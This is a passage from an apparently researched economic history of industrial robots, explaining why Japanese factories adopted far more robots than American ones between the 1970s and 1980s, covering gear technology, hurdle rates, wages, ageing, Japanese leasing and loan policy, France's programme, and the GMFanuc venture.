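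The strain-wave gear, a type of precision reducer, was an American invention that C. Walton Musser applied to patent in 1955. It consists mainly of a rigid ring with teeth on the inside, a thin flexible cup with teeth on the outside, and an oval cam that turns inside the cup. The cam bends the cup into an oval, so the cup's teeth meet the ring's only at the two ends of the oval. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each full turn of the cam moves the cup back by two teeth, or one hundredth of a turn. A single small gear therefore gives a reduction of 100 to one, with very little play between the teeth.

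The Japanese company Hasegawa Gear obtained strain-wave gear technology from the United States in 1964 and shipped its first unit in 1965. Kodaira reports that European robot makers, including Asea and KUKA, were the first to use the gears, in the early 1970s, after a German subsidiary gave out samples. Robots' constant starting, stopping and reversing wore the gears heavily, so the manufacturer developed a special series for robots and began selling it in 1977. By the 1980s, almost every robot maker was using strain-wave gears.

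Japanese firms also made other reducers. Sumitomo had produced the cycloidal gear, a German design, since 1939, and early robot makers used it. In 1985 Teijin Seiki (now Nabtesco) introduced a reducer designed specifically for robots.

Given these dates, the reducers can explain at most part of Japan's lead. The 1977 gear arrived just before Japanese robot production took off, so it may have helped Japan take the lead. But European makers could also buy strain-wave gears, and had used them first. Teijin Seiki's reducer arrived when Japan was already well ahead. Good local suppliers probably made it easier to improve robots quickly, but they did not give Japanese makers exclusive access to parts.

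Direct-drive motors move a robot's joints without gears, which removes the friction and play that gears introduce. In 1981 Haruhiko Asada and Takeo Kanade, two Japanese scientists working at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, built the first experimental direct-drive arm, three years before Adept's commercial one.

The company timeline of NSK, a bearing maker, does not quite match the account that NSK acquired Adept's motors by buying their supplier in 1986. The timeline lists a direct-drive motor for factory automation, the Megatorque, as a world first in 1984. NSK may already have been working with the American supplier, or the timeline may include a product that NSK acquired only later. The motor could still be American in origin, but the 1984 date leaves some doubt about when it passed to NSK.

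The motor mattered less to the industry than the strain-wave gear. Adept's robot was fast, moving at up to nine metres a second, but the version Kawasaki sold in Japan cost nearly twice as much as an ordinary SCARA robot, and most robot makers kept using gears.

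## Why Japanese factories installed more robots than American ones

In 1978 Japanese factories had 10,095 robots in service and American factories had 2,831. By 1982 Japan had added nearly 22,000, for a total of 31,900, while the United States had added about 4,400, for a total of 7,232. These figures come from Hogge and Cutchin, who used the narrower American definition of a robot.

Japan took the lead only in the mid-1970s. According to Tani's *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (1987), the United States had 1,200 industrial robots in 1974 and Japan had 1,000. By 1976, Japan had 3,600 and the United States had 2,000. American manufacturing also employed more people (18.8 million in 1982, against 11.5 million in Japan), so Japan's lead was wider in robots per employee than in total robots. The table converts Tani's figures to robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

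| Year | Japan | Sweden | West Germany | United States | Japan as a multiple of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 5.9 | 6.8 | not given | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 1980 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 1982 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 1984 | 55.5 | 35.6 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1985 | 75.3 | not given | 11.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |

The 1978 row is the least certain. Tani counted only 6,500 robots in Japan that year. The multiple would be 6.6 using Hogge and Cutchin's stocks for both countries. The two counts for Japan nearly agree from 1980 on.

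Tani's figures also change how Sweden compares with Japan, with Sweden barely ahead in 1980 and behind from 1981. Hogge and Cutchin quote a ratio of one robot for every 4,000 Japanese workers, but this cannot be right for 1982, because 31,900 robots would then imply about 128 million workers, more than Japan's whole population.

Tani went on to express the gaps in years. He assumed that robot density in every country climbed the same curve and that countries differed only in how far along it they were:

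log₁₀(density) = A + a × (year − lag)

Here A is a constant, a is the growth rate all the countries share, and the lag is the number of years a country trails Japan. The best fit gave a growth rate of 47 percent a year. The United States trailed Japan by 4.3 years, West Germany by 4.9, Italy by 5.8, France by 6.3 and Britain by 7.5. At that growth rate, a country 4.3 years behind has only about a fifth as many robots per worker as Japan.

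The American lag behind Japan changed over time, which the single figure doesn't show. In 1978 American factories had the robot density Japan had reached three years earlier. By 1982 they were almost six years behind, because American robot use had grown slowly in the late 1970s. After 1980 it grew about as fast as everyone else's, and the lag stopped lengthening. An explanation of the gap therefore has to account for the slow growth of the late 1970s as well as a lasting difference between the two countries.

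### Many firms with a few robots

A country can have a lot of robots because many firms use them or because each firm uses many. Mansfield measured these two factors separately, using data from 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones.

To measure how quickly robots spread from firm to firm, Mansfield counted the years between an industry's first robot and the date when half of its major potential users had at least one. The average was about 12 years in ten American industries and about 8 in four Japanese ones. He compared them using a model he had proposed in 1961 and had since applied to innovations as different as diesel locomotives and numerically controlled machine tools (Mansfield 1990, *Robots and the Imitation Process*). In models of this kind, a firm is more likely to adopt a machine when more of its rivals have it, so the number of users rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly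 again. Once Mansfield allowed for Japan's later start, no difference in speed remained. Japanese firms moved faster because they could learn from what American firms had already tried.

The averages cover different sets of industries, and the industry figures are more uneven:

| Industry | Years until half of major users had robots, United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15 | 6 |
| Electrical equipment | 17 | 2 |
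| Metals | 3 (steel), 20 (other metals) | 9 |
| Machinery | 16 (machine tools and industrial machinery), 18 (farm and construction machinery) | 15 |

In machinery the two countries were almost level, but in cars Japanese firms may have overtaken American ones. If the count starts with the first robots at General Motors in 1961 and at a Toyota group plant in 1967, half of the American car makers had robots by about 1976 and half of the Japanese by about 1973. Learning from a pioneer explains how a latecomer catches up, but it's less obvious that it explains overtaking. Neither country had many car makers, though, so one company's decision could move these dates by years.

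American firms were also not slow to automate in general. Half of the potential users of numerically controlled machine tools had adopted them within about five years, less than half the time robots took to reach the same share.

The large difference was in how many robots each firm used. In 1985 Japanese firms in Mansfield's sample used four to eight times as many robots per employee as American firms in the same industry. Tani's multiple of 7.3 for all manufacturing falls within that range. So by the mid-1980s a typical large American manufacturer in these industries had tried robots but was using only a few. Hogge and Cutchin report that one American car maker put 25 welding robots into its Kansas City plant in 1975 and then made no other major addition for several years.

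Some of Japan's extra robots did work that robots rarely did elsewhere. Electrical and electronics firms accounted for 34 percent of the robots installed in Japan between 1978 and 1985, and used most of them for assembly. The same industry had 11.5 percent of Britain's robots and about 9 percent of Italy's. In the United States, nearly half of all robots were in car making and related industries. But electronics cannot account for most of the gap. Without that industry's robots, Japan would still have had nearly five times the American density, even with the American total unchanged. Tani found that Japanese car makers had more than twice the robot density of car makers in other countries.

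### The return a robot had to earn

Mansfield attributes much of the difference in depth to hurdle rates, the minimum yearly returns firms required before approving an investment. Japanese firms often bought robots that returned 20 percent a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30 percent or more.

Suppose a factory is considering a robot that costs $58,000, close to the average price of an American robot in 1982. Installation adds $101,500, or 175 percent of the price, which is the bottom of the range that American buyers reported to Hogge and Cutchin. The project then costs $159,500. If it saves $40,000 a year, the return is about 25 percent. A firm that requires a 20 percent return would buy the robot, but one that requires 30 percent would not.

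This simple return ignores the fact that robots wear out. Over a 12-year working life, the same project yields about 23 percent a year, which is still between the two hurdle rates. To meet the American firm's rate, the robot would have to save about $48,000 a year instead of $40,000, or installation would have to cost no more than about 130 percent of the robot's price.

A factory usually gives its first few robots the jobs where they save the most, such as spot welding or unloading a hot press. Those jobs can clear either hurdle. The lower hurdle matters for later robots, such as the tenth or the fiftieth, when the best jobs are already taken. This would explain why American firms were not much slower to buy a first robot but bought far fewer afterwards.

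Mansfield estimated from the Japanese firms' data that their robot use would have fallen by half or more if they had applied American hurdle rates. Halving Japanese use would still leave a gap of two to four times, down from four to eight. Unless the fall had been much more than half, something else was also keeping American robot use down. The estimate depends on how well the firms knew the returns on their own robots.

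Economists disagreed about why American firms required higher returns. Mansfield cites the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan, who thought American firms tended to exaggerate their cost of capital, the return they had to pay lenders and shareholders. Other economists thought capital really was more expensive in the United States. One possible reason, given in the National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, is that Americans saved little. Interest rates were also high in the early 1980s, while some Japanese users could lease robots on government-subsidised terms. Mansfield's figures fit both explanations. If Kaplan was right, American managers could have closed part of the gap by correcting a mistake, but if capital was more expensive, turning down a 25 percent return may have been sensible.

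They give less support to the popular idea that Japanese managers were simply more patient. American robot makers in his sample put 17 percent of their research spending into projects expected to last more than five years, compared with 10 percent for Japanese robot makers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also indirect, because it covers the firms that made robots rather than the factories that bought them.

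### Wages and the supply of workers

The Commerce Department's 1991 assessment gives different reasons. It argues that early robots suited countries short of labour, such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany. The United States had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. American unions disliked automation, and robots were hard to fit to older American machinery. The assessment's summary gives no measurements for any of these reasons, but some can be tested using other sources.

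Low wages do not explain why American factories installed fewer robots than Japanese ones, because American wages were higher. In Tani's figures for 1984, converted into dollars, the average manufacturing wage was $9.19 an hour in the United States, the highest of the eight countries, compared with $6.82 in Japan and $6.51 in Sweden.

At those wages, the robot in the invented example, which replaces one worker on each of two shifts at 2,000 hours a year per shift, would save about $37,000 a year in the United States and about $27,000 in Japan. On a $159,500 project, the annual return is 23 percent in the United States and 17 percent in Japan. Based on wages alone, the American factory would have had more reason to buy the robot.

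Robot prices could have offset this. In 1984 the more advanced Japanese robots sold for an average of $48,200 at home, while servo-controlled American robots averaged $77,000. At the Japanese price, and with installation still at 175 percent, the Japanese return rises to just over 20 percent. But the two averages probably cover different mixes of robots, since Japanese factories bought many small assembly machines. Tani assumed that the same type of robot sold for similar prices in different countries, because makers traded robots internationally.

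Tani tested the link between wages and robot density across the eight countries. Wages accounted for 81 percent of the variation in density when the United States was excluded, but 19 percent when it was included (both wages and density were measured on a logarithmic scale). Based on the line fitted to the other seven countries, a country paying American wages would have had about 165 robots per 10,000 employees, but the United States had 7.5.

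Tani attributed the mismatch to the unusually strong dollar of 1984, which inflated American wages when he converted them. The United States would have fitted the pattern at 124 yen to the dollar, close to the 1987 rate, instead of the 1984 rate of about 238. The exchange rate may be part of the explanation, but the correction cuts American wages nearly in half relative to everyone else's, and Tani made it only after the United States had failed to fit. Seven countries are also very few for such a test, and the United States, whose low robot use needs explaining, is the one that doesn't fit.

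A shortage of workers can lead a factory to buy robots even where wages are not high. If it cannot fill its welding or painting jobs at the going rate, a robot lets it produce more instead of only saving a wage. Japanese car makers had this problem in the late 1960s, when Kawasaki began making Unimates. The shortage fits the beginning of Japanese robot use better than its fastest growth. Between 1974 and 1979, as Japan pulled ahead, paid employment in Japanese manufacturing fell from 12.0 million to 11.1 million, while the robot stock rose from 1,000 to 9,100. Employment then grew to 12.4 million by 1985, and robot use kept growing. Particular jobs may still have been short of workers, since young people could avoid hot or dirty work even when total employment was falling. But the national figures do not show that a general shortage drove the growth.

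The reverse argument for the United States is more plausible for the recession of 1981 to 1983 than for the whole period. Manufacturing employment fell from 20.2 million to 18.4 million in those two years, so firms could easily find workers whatever the average wage. Some firms also cut costs without relying on robots. Hogge and Cutchin describe how the largest American appliance maker planned to have 145 robots in its plants by the end of 1983, while the second- and third-largest installed few. Those two firms won pay concessions from their workers, managed their parts inventory more tightly, and redesigned products to use fewer parts. This illustrates how an available workforce could hold back robot use, but the evidence comes from one industry in a bad year.

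### Job security and unions

Large Japanese companies generally kept their regular employees until retirement, so a welder replaced by a robot could expect another job in the same firm. Most Japanese unions represented workers at a single company and had an interest in its success. An American welder was more likely to be laid off and had more reason to resist robots. American managers who expected a dispute might have chosen not to install them.

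This is a reasonable account of how people would behave, but neither Mansfield nor Tani measured it. Job security can also weaken the financial case for robots, because a company that cannot dismiss workers must keep paying any welder a robot replaces. The robot then saves money only if the firm has other useful work for the welder. A growing firm usually does, but in a shrinking one the promise of a job for life makes a robot a worse investment.

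*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) provides better evidence on unions, from a later period. It compares robot adoption in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. Countries where union bargaining was more widespread adopted more robots, as did countries with stronger employment protection and higher taxes on labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that these institutions make labour more expensive, which gives firms a reason to replace it. Unions could still have delayed robots at particular American plants, but the comparison is evidence against strong unions being a general obstacle. It doesn't show that Japanese company unions were special, because Japan is not among the 60 countries.

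### Ageing

Acemoglu and Restrepo set out mainly to test whether ageing leads to automation. Industrial robots mostly do manual production work, which younger and middle-aged people usually do. When these workers become scarce compared with older ones, their wages rise, and machines that can replace them become more profitable.

To test this, the economists measured how much the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55 would change between 1990 and 2025. They included the forecast years because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to consider which workers it could hire later. A rise of ten percentage points in the ratio went with 16 more robots per 10,000 industrial workers by 2014, compared with an average increase of about 30 over the period. Differences in ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation between countries in robot adoption.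 With Germany's demographic trends, the United States would have closed about half of its gap with Germany.

Some third factor might affect both ageing and robot adoption. Plentiful factory jobs, for example, might attract young immigrants and also change how many robots a country installs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which demand for robots in the 2000s could not have influenced. The estimated effect was slightly larger. Ageing countries also imported more of other automatic machinery but not more computers or hand-operated machine tools, as one would expect if the machines were replacing production workers.

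This is much stronger evidence than exists for any of the other labour explanations, but it does not directly concern Japan's rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo left Japan out because its official count stopped including some dedicated machines in 2000. Their data also begin in 1993, almost twenty years after Japan passed the United States. The study shows that firms respond to a shrinking supply of production workers, but not whether Japanese firms in 1978 were already responding to the ageing they could foresee.

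Ageing could help explain why Japan's lead in robot density did not last. In 2014 Japan had 138 robots per 10,000 industrial workers, compared with 84 in the United States, 171 in Germany and 197 in South Korea. Japan's density was therefore less than twice the American figure, down from about seven times in Tani's counts. The two sets of counts are only roughly comparable, because the 2014 figures use a different definition and cover a broader group of workers. South Korea had both the most robots per worker and the fastest ageing among the countries in the study.

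### Old plants and the people who ran them

About 90 percent of the robots sold in the United States in 1983 had to work with equipment that was often 10 to 20 years old. A witness at the Trade Commission's hearing called this one of the biggest problems the industry faced. A robot has to receive parts in the right position and exchange signals with the machines around it, and older machines often had to be altered to make this possible, which raised the cost of installation. In the invented example, reducing that cost from 175 to 130 percent of the robot's price helps the American buyer as much as lowering the hurdle from 30 to 25 percent. Old equipment could therefore have mattered a great deal, but Hogge and Cutchin give no matching figure for Japan, so we can't tell how much of the difference it explains.

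American engineers also doubted that robots were the best machines to buy. The Institute of Industrial Engineers surveyed its members in 1983 and found that 81 percent of their firms had invested in some kind of automated equipment, but only 29 percent had bought robots. The engineers rated other automated equipment as better for productivity, and they were usually the ones who had to justify a purchase.

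The manufacturing director of the world's largest computer maker, which had 500 robots, went further. He argued that firms were wrong to justify robots by the direct labour they saved, because direct labour made up only 5 to 15 percent of a product's cost. He said that redesigning the product was often a cheaper way to raise productivity. The National Academies describe an IBM printer that supports his argument. Its designers simplified it so much for machine assembly that a person could put it together by hand in minutes.

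If American engineers counted only the wages saved, they left out gains in quality and steadier production. Their firms would then have underestimated the return on robots while also requiring a high one. None of the comparisons shows whether Japanese engineers counted these gains more fully.

American managers may also have got less out of the machines they did buy. In a 1986 study cited by the National Academies, the Harvard researcher Ramchandran Jaikumar compared 35 American and 60 Japanese flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machines that can make many different parts. The American systems made about a tenth as many kinds of part and could not run unattended for a whole shift. Many did worse than the conventional machines they had replaced. Jaikumar attributed this to management rather than the technology.

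Flexible manufacturing systems are larger and more complicated than a single robot, so the result may not apply to a welding arm on a car line. If it does, the same robot saved less money in an American factory than in a Japanese one. An American manager who rejected the robot might then have been right about its return in that plant, and a lower hurdle rate alone would not have made it worth buying.

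## What government support did in Japan and elsewhere

The Japanese government also made robots cheaper to buy, but it started late. Robot makers had little or no government help until the late 1970s, according to *Industrial Policy* (1982), a set of case studies by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A 1971 law had made the industry eligible for tax relief and loans, but the one research project that followed, for a factory without workers, proved too ambitious and ended within a few years. The robot makers' association paid for market surveys and publicity with money from sports events that the machinery industry sponsored.

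A 1978 law on the machinery and information industries gave officials a framework for promoting wider use of robots. Most of the practical measures began in 1980. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) aimed them mainly at small and medium-sized firms, which had less capital than large ones and more trouble attracting workers.

### The robot leasing company

The best-known measure was the Japan Robot Leasing Company, or JAROL, which opened in April 1980. Its owners were 24 robot makers and 10 insurance companies, and seven general leasing companies joined them by the end of the year. Together they put in 114 million yen, or about $475,000 at Hogge and Cutchin's rate of 240 yen to the dollar. The government bought no shares, but its Japan Development Bank lent JAROL about 60 percent of its operating funds at preferential rates. Commercial and long-term credit banks lent the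 rest.

When a small manufacturer wanted a robot from one of the member companies, JAROL bought it and paid the robot maker in full at once. The manufacturer then paid JAROL in instalments over about five years. The robot maker did not carry the risk that the manufacturer would stop paying. The devices JAROL leased in 1982 were worth about $33,000 each. Over 60 months, that is about $550 a month before interest, or roughly half the average monthly pay of a Japanese factory worker in 1984.

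JAROL's loans from the Development Bank were cheaper partly because the bank released the whole loan. A city bank might keep back 10 to 20 percent as a deposit, so the borrower paid interest on money it could not use. At an interest rate of 8 percent, this raises the true cost to between 8.9 and 10 percent, ignoring anything the deposit earned. If the Development Bank's lower rate and the lack of a deposit together saved three percentage points on 60 percent of JAROL's funds, the cost of financing a robot would fall by 1.8 points a year. By comparison, the gap between the returns that Japanese and American firms demanded from a robot was often ten points or more.

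MITI had used the same method for computers. In 1961 Japanese computer makers could not match the leases IBM offered, so they asked the ministry for help. This led to a joint leasing company with loans from the Development Bank. In fiscal 1980 the bank lent the leasing company almost 48 billion yen and JAROL 420 million, less than one percent as much.

Many robot makers opposed JAROL, and talks with the government lasted about a year before it opened. A representative of one maker told GAO that the companies felt they had to join because the government backed it. They may have disliked official involvement, but their reluctance also suggests that a lack of customer finance was not their most pressing problem.

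JAROL nevertheless grew quickly. In its first full year it signed 52 leases worth 1.1 billion yen, more than twice what it had expected. It leased 435 devices worth $14 million in 1981 and about 790 worth $26 million in 1982. The 1982 leases financed about 4 percent of Japan's $599 million in robot shipments that year. If JAROL leased none of the simple machines that the American definition of a robot excludes, its share of the remaining shipments was a little over 5 percent. Over the two years it leased about 1,225 devices, equal to about 4 percent of the robots in service in Japan at the end of 1982.

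Some of these customers would have bought a robot anyway, so JAROL's effect on sales was probably smaller than its share of sales. But MITI officials estimated that small and medium-sized firms held 90 percent of the leases, and private leasing companies often turned such firms away. Many of them might well have gone without robots if JAROL had not leased to them.

### Safety loans, tax relief and research

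A less famous scheme began in 1980, when two state lenders started offering small and medium-sized firms cheap ten-year loans for robots that would take over dirty or dangerous work. Its first-year budget was 5.8 billion yen, about 14 times what the Development Bank lent JAROL.

Japanese robot shipments in 1980 were worth 78.4 billion yen. If the lenders had used their entire budget, the safety loans and JAROL's first year of leases would together have paid for about 9 percent of that. Large companies, which bought many of the other robots, could still benefit from a tax allowance.

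The allowance let a firm deduct an extra 13 percent of a robot's price from its taxable profit in the first year. Hogge and Cutchin say the rate was 13 percent from 1980 to 1982 and 10 percent from 1983 to 1985. GAO, writing a year earlier, describes a three-year scheme that would end in March 1983, with the lower rate in its final year. The government may have extended the scheme between the two reports.

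An extra deduction in the first year means smaller deductions later, so the firm gains only by delaying some of its tax. For the $58,000 robot in the earlier example, an extra deduction of $7,540 would save the firm $3,770 in first-year tax at a 50 percent tax rate. If the firm pays this back five years later on average, and can earn 10 percent a year on the money until then, the gain is worth about $1,400. That is 2.5 percent of the robot's price and less than one percent of the project's total cost, including installation. GAO reports one estimate that put the total first-year deduction, with every available allowance, at up to 52.5 percent of the price. Most of that came from ordinary depreciation and allowances other than the special one for robots.

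The robot association also gave its members interest-free loans to test the market for new robots. The government subsidised new applications and paid for translations of foreign technical articles. Hogge and Cutchin give no totals for this help.

The largest research scheme was a seven-year, 30 billion yen national programme (about $18 million a year) to improve robots' senses, movement and programming languages. Hogge and Cutchin date it to 1982, but GAO reported in October of that year that officials had postponed the planned April start because money was short. Either way, the programme came too late to explain the robots Japanese factories were already using. Universities and public institutes had small budgets, about $1.5 million in 1979 excluding salaries, and the robot makers did most of the country's robotics research in their own laboratories.

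### American defence research

The US government was spending more on robotics research than the Japanese programme would have cost. The Defense Department gave $26.7 million to research institutions and robot users in 1982 and $44 million in 1983. The 1982 sum was slightly more than the $26.5 million that American robot makers in Hogge and Cutchin's survey spent on their own research that year.

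Little federal research money reached the robot makers directly. The only such funding that any of them reported was a modest National Science Foundation grant to a producer of educational robots. The Navy was studying robots that could fight fires and handle munitions on ships. The Air Force spent $4 million on aircraft inspection and repair, machining, and spraying protective coatings. Some of this work could have helped ordinary factories, and the Office of Naval Research had also supported robotics centres at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University that trained people and developed general methods. But the Commerce Department concluded in 1991 that the largest share of government help had gone to space and military projects with "little direct commercial application".

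The same assessment estimated that less than 5 percent of the world's commercial robot research had American funding. But so few American robot makers remained by 1991 that the low share was partly a result of the industry's decline, which makes it weak evidence that a lack of research money caused the decline.

JAROL and the safety loans put robots into factories, and each sale gave a Japanese maker income and another customer who could report faults. An American defence grant could produce a better sensor without bringing a robot maker any orders. This difference probably mattered more than the size of the research budgets.

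### France's robot programme

France spent far more than either country in relation to the size of its industry. Its government budgeted $350 million over 1983 to 1985 for research, training, industrial development and cheap loans to robot users. The country then had about 1,000 robots, almost 60 percent of them imported. French makers produced less than $28 million worth in 1982, which was less than a quarter of the average yearly budget.

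The table uses Hogge and Cutchin's figures, which differ in what they cover. Japan's total leaves out leasing and tax relief, and West Germany's includes money for some work on other technologies.

| Country | Government funding | Average per year | Robots in service, about 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Seven-year research programme, $125 million | $18 million | 31,900 |
| United States | Defence research, 1982–83, $71 million | $35 million | 7,232 |
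| West Germany | 46 research projects since 1974, $32 million | $3 million | 3,500 |
| France | Robotics budget, 1983–85, $350 million | $117 million | 1,000 |

The table shows that a country could have many robots without a large public budget for them. France spent heavily because it was behind, so the table is not evidence that public money failed to help.

The French government had considered supporting robots eight years earlier. The Engineer's *This week in 1975 industrial robotics* describes a report to the government that gave "little encouragement" to the idea. The report predicted no major technical improvement in programmable robots before 1978, but Yaskawa and Fanuc had both built electric robots by then. By the time France committed substantial funding, Japanese makers had several years' experience building electric robots for demanding customers.

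The money was also hard to use well. A separate French plan for machine tools, begun in 1981, failed partly because officials overestimated demand and many producers refused to join the mergers the government wanted. The government also invited foreign robot makers to build factories in France and form joint ventures with French firms. This could bring in jobs and skills quickly, but it would not by itself give France its own robot makers. Hogge and Cutchin expected France to keep relying on foreign robots and expertise in the near term.

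The programme did not bring France level with its neighbours in robot use. About 25 years later, France had almost 36,000 robots, compared with 63,000 in Italy and more than 150,000 in Germany, according to a government answer published by France's National Assembly. France was installing about 4,000 a year, Italy 6,500 and Germany 16,000, so the gap was still growing. Tani estimated that in the mid-1980s France had been only about half a year behind Italy in robots per worker.

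The later figures cannot show what the programme achieved, because so much else happened in those 25 years. France might have had even fewer robots without it. But three years of generous funding did not create a lasting advantage, and French robots remained concentrated in large companies, especially car makers. Japan had aimed its loans and leases at the smaller firms that France was still struggling to reach.

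### How much credit Japanese policy deserves

Several American observers gave Japanese policy much of the credit. Lynn's *Japanese Robotics* (1983) said that "an elaborate set of government policies" underlay Japan's early success, but warned Americans against copying them uncritically. *Robots* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago newsletter, listed government support as the first reason for Japan's success. It argued that cheap loans and tax incentives built a large home market, which let makers test their robots, produce enough of them to bring down costs, and then export at low prices. Exports rose from an average of 4 percent of Japanese robot output in 1977–80 to 28 percent in 1984.

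People closer to the Japanese industry were less sure. One analyst told GAO that robot makers did not need the help, because they were large, diversified companies that could pay for their own research. Steel and car firms had been much weaker when the government first supported them. Some industry representatives thought the measures were useful for creating demand among small firms, but said the industry would have kept developing without them. MITI officials defended their role in long-term research and in helping small firms, but admitted it was too early to measure the results. However, officials wanted to justify their programmes, and companies hoping to export had reason to play down any subsidy.

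The dates support the doubters. Japan passed the United States in the number of robots in use between 1974 and 1976, at least four years before JAROL opened. Tani's counts imply that Japan's stock of robots grew by about 55 percent a year from 1974 to 1979 and about 52 percent a year from 1979 to 1982, so growth did not speed up when the loans and leases arrived. It might have slowed without them, since a larger stock is harder to expand at the same rate. But American robot use was also growing fast by then, with almost no direct government help, and Japan's lead in robots per worker stopped widening after 1982.

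The Chicago Fed's argument about the home market is still good. Japanese makers learned from their domestic customers, and large sales at home probably helped them cut prices. But its claim that government support created that market is weak, because the market was already well ahead of the American one when most of the support began. The 1980 measures may have helped makers increase production just before exports rose, but they financed too small a share of sales to have been the main cause.

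Broader policies are harder to rule out as a cause of Japan's lead. GAO notes that the Japanese government had kept interest rates low throughout the postwar period to encourage all kinds of investment. Cheap credit would have helped factories buy robots in 1975 as well as in 1982, and it could be one reason Japanese firms accepted lower returns. If so, the government contributed to the lead before it had a robot policy, and JAROL's accounts would cover only a small part of the government's support.

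## General Motors, Fanuc and the American exit, 1982–1991

While the Japanese government was helping small firms buy robots, General Motors, the largest American buyer, founded GMFanuc Robotics with the Japanese robot maker Fanuc on 23 June 1982. Each company owned half. The venture began with 70 employees at General Motors' technical centre in Warren, Michigan, according to The Auto Channel (2002).

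General Motors planned to use 5,000 robots for assembly and another 4,000 for loading machines by 1990, more than the whole country had in 1982. It also hoped to sell robots to other companies. But it could not expand its production fast enough and failed to find a suitable American partner, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987), a profile of Fanuc's chief executive, Seiuemon Inaba. Unimation was the obvious candidate, since it had developed the small PUMA robot with General Motors. Fortune does not explain why General Motors passed it over, but one reason may have been that Unimation had no large electric robot.

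Fanuc could make reliable robots cheaply, partly because it used so many itself. By 1987 it had more than 400 robots at its main site, slightly more than it had production workers. One of its plants made 18,000 electric motors a month with 70 workers and 130 robots. Fanuc had first redesigned the motors with far fewer parts so that robots could assemble them. It later cut the number of parts in a motor controller from 1,070 to 573, and the assembly time from 90 minutes to six.

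General Motors brought large orders, managers who knew how car plants worked, and access to American software. Miller reports that Inaba wanted Americans to write the software and Japanese firms to build the hardware. GMFanuc's American engineers developed Karel, a language for programming a robot's movements, and Fanuc gained the use of it.

Fanuc kept most of the manufacturing. In 1985 it built almost all of GMFanuc's robots in Japan, and the American staff turned them into systems for particular factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. The only robots GMFanuc assembled in the United States were complex painting robots for car plants. Most research on the robots themselves also took place in Japan, according to GAO's *High-Technology Competitiveness* (1992). GMFanuc nevertheless estimated that about half the value of its sales came from work done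 in the United States.

### How the venture shrank the market for other makers

GMFanuc sold 332 robots in 1983 and 1,208 in 1984. Its 1984 sales of $102.8 million gave it 26 percent of the American market, about twice the share of Cincinnati Milacron, the previous leader. About 70 percent of its business came from General Motors, which therefore bought roughly $72 million of robots from its own joint venture, or 18 percent of the American market that year.

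Rival robot makers complained that General Motors favoured GMFanuc. Many of GMFanuc's managers had come from General Motors and knew the people placing the orders. An executive at one rival told the Los Angeles Times that some firms had lost orders despite offering lower prices. General Motors managers privately admitted there might have been isolated cases of favouritism early on. GMFanuc's president, Eric Mittelstadt, argued that the company won orders on merit and already sold more robots outside the car industry than any competitor. But Ford and Chrysler bought very little from it.

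Low prices were part of GMFanuc's appeal. A company spokesman claimed that competition from GMFanuc had cut the average price of a spot-welding robot from about $120,000 to $70,000. This probably exaggerates the fall. The buyers in Hogge and Cutchin's 1983 trade study paid yearly averages of $64,000 to $94,000 for American spot-welding robots between 1979 and 1983. The spokesman's $120,000 figure may include welding equipment as well as the robot. But an independent analyst at the brokerage Prudential-Bache agreed that Fanuc's robots were considerably cheaper than competitors'.

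General Motors' orders also gave GMFanuc the production volume and experience to compete for other customers. American makers needed that volume too. They had been losing money since at least 1979, before GMFanuc was formed, and the new company took many of the orders that could have helped them recover. General Electric, IBM and Westinghouse also set up their own robot businesses, which, as the Chicago Fed points out, removed more potential customers from the open market.

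### From hydraulic to electric robots

The car makers' move to electric robots in the early 1980s made Unimation's expertise in hydraulics less valuable. Electric robots needed servo motors and electronic controls instead of hydraulic valves, and Fanuc already made the motors and the controls in large numbers for machine tools.

The Commerce Department's 1991 assessment describes an unnamed "major user-turned-producer" that continued with hydraulic robots after the market had moved to electric ones. Westinghouse fits the description best, because it used robots in its own factories and then bought Unimation.

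The shift from hydraulic to electric robots was harder to see in 1983, when hydraulic robots were still the most common. Hogge and Cutchin sorted robots by job, such as welding or painting, as the industry did, so their sales figures could not show electric robots replacing hydraulic ones. They did report that some buyers wanted a type of drive that neither American nor foreign makers offered for the job.

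Electric drive does not explain the whole American decline, since Unimation already had some experience of it from the PUMA.

### Selling other companies' robots

Many American firms entered the business by importing robots or licensing foreign designs. Hogge and Cutchin list 24 agreements between American and foreign robot companies, 18 of which brought foreign robots or technology to the United States. Ten of those 18 were with Japanese firms. General Electric took licences from Hitachi, Volkswagen and an Italian maker, and IBM bought robots from the Japanese firm Sankyo Seiki. Westinghouse had agreements with Komatsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Olivetti.

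A new company could buy a general-purpose arm abroad, add an American gripper and controller, and sell the result without designing a robot. Firms were in a hurry because the press was predicting an enormous market. But there were already more sellers than buyers, and an industry spokesman told the Trade Commission that "people have discovered robots, but they haven't started to buy them yet".

Imports of complete robots rose from 66 in 1979 to an expected 999 in 1983, and their average price fell by half, to about $29,000. Imports of robot parts and subassemblies grew even faster in value, from $126,000 to an expected $15.2 million. Imported parts rose from less than 1 percent of the value of American makers' robot shipments in 1979 to 9 percent in 1983. Some were spares for imported robots, but American makers were also buying more of their components abroad, so a robot counted as American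 in the shipment figures could contain a good deal of foreign machinery.

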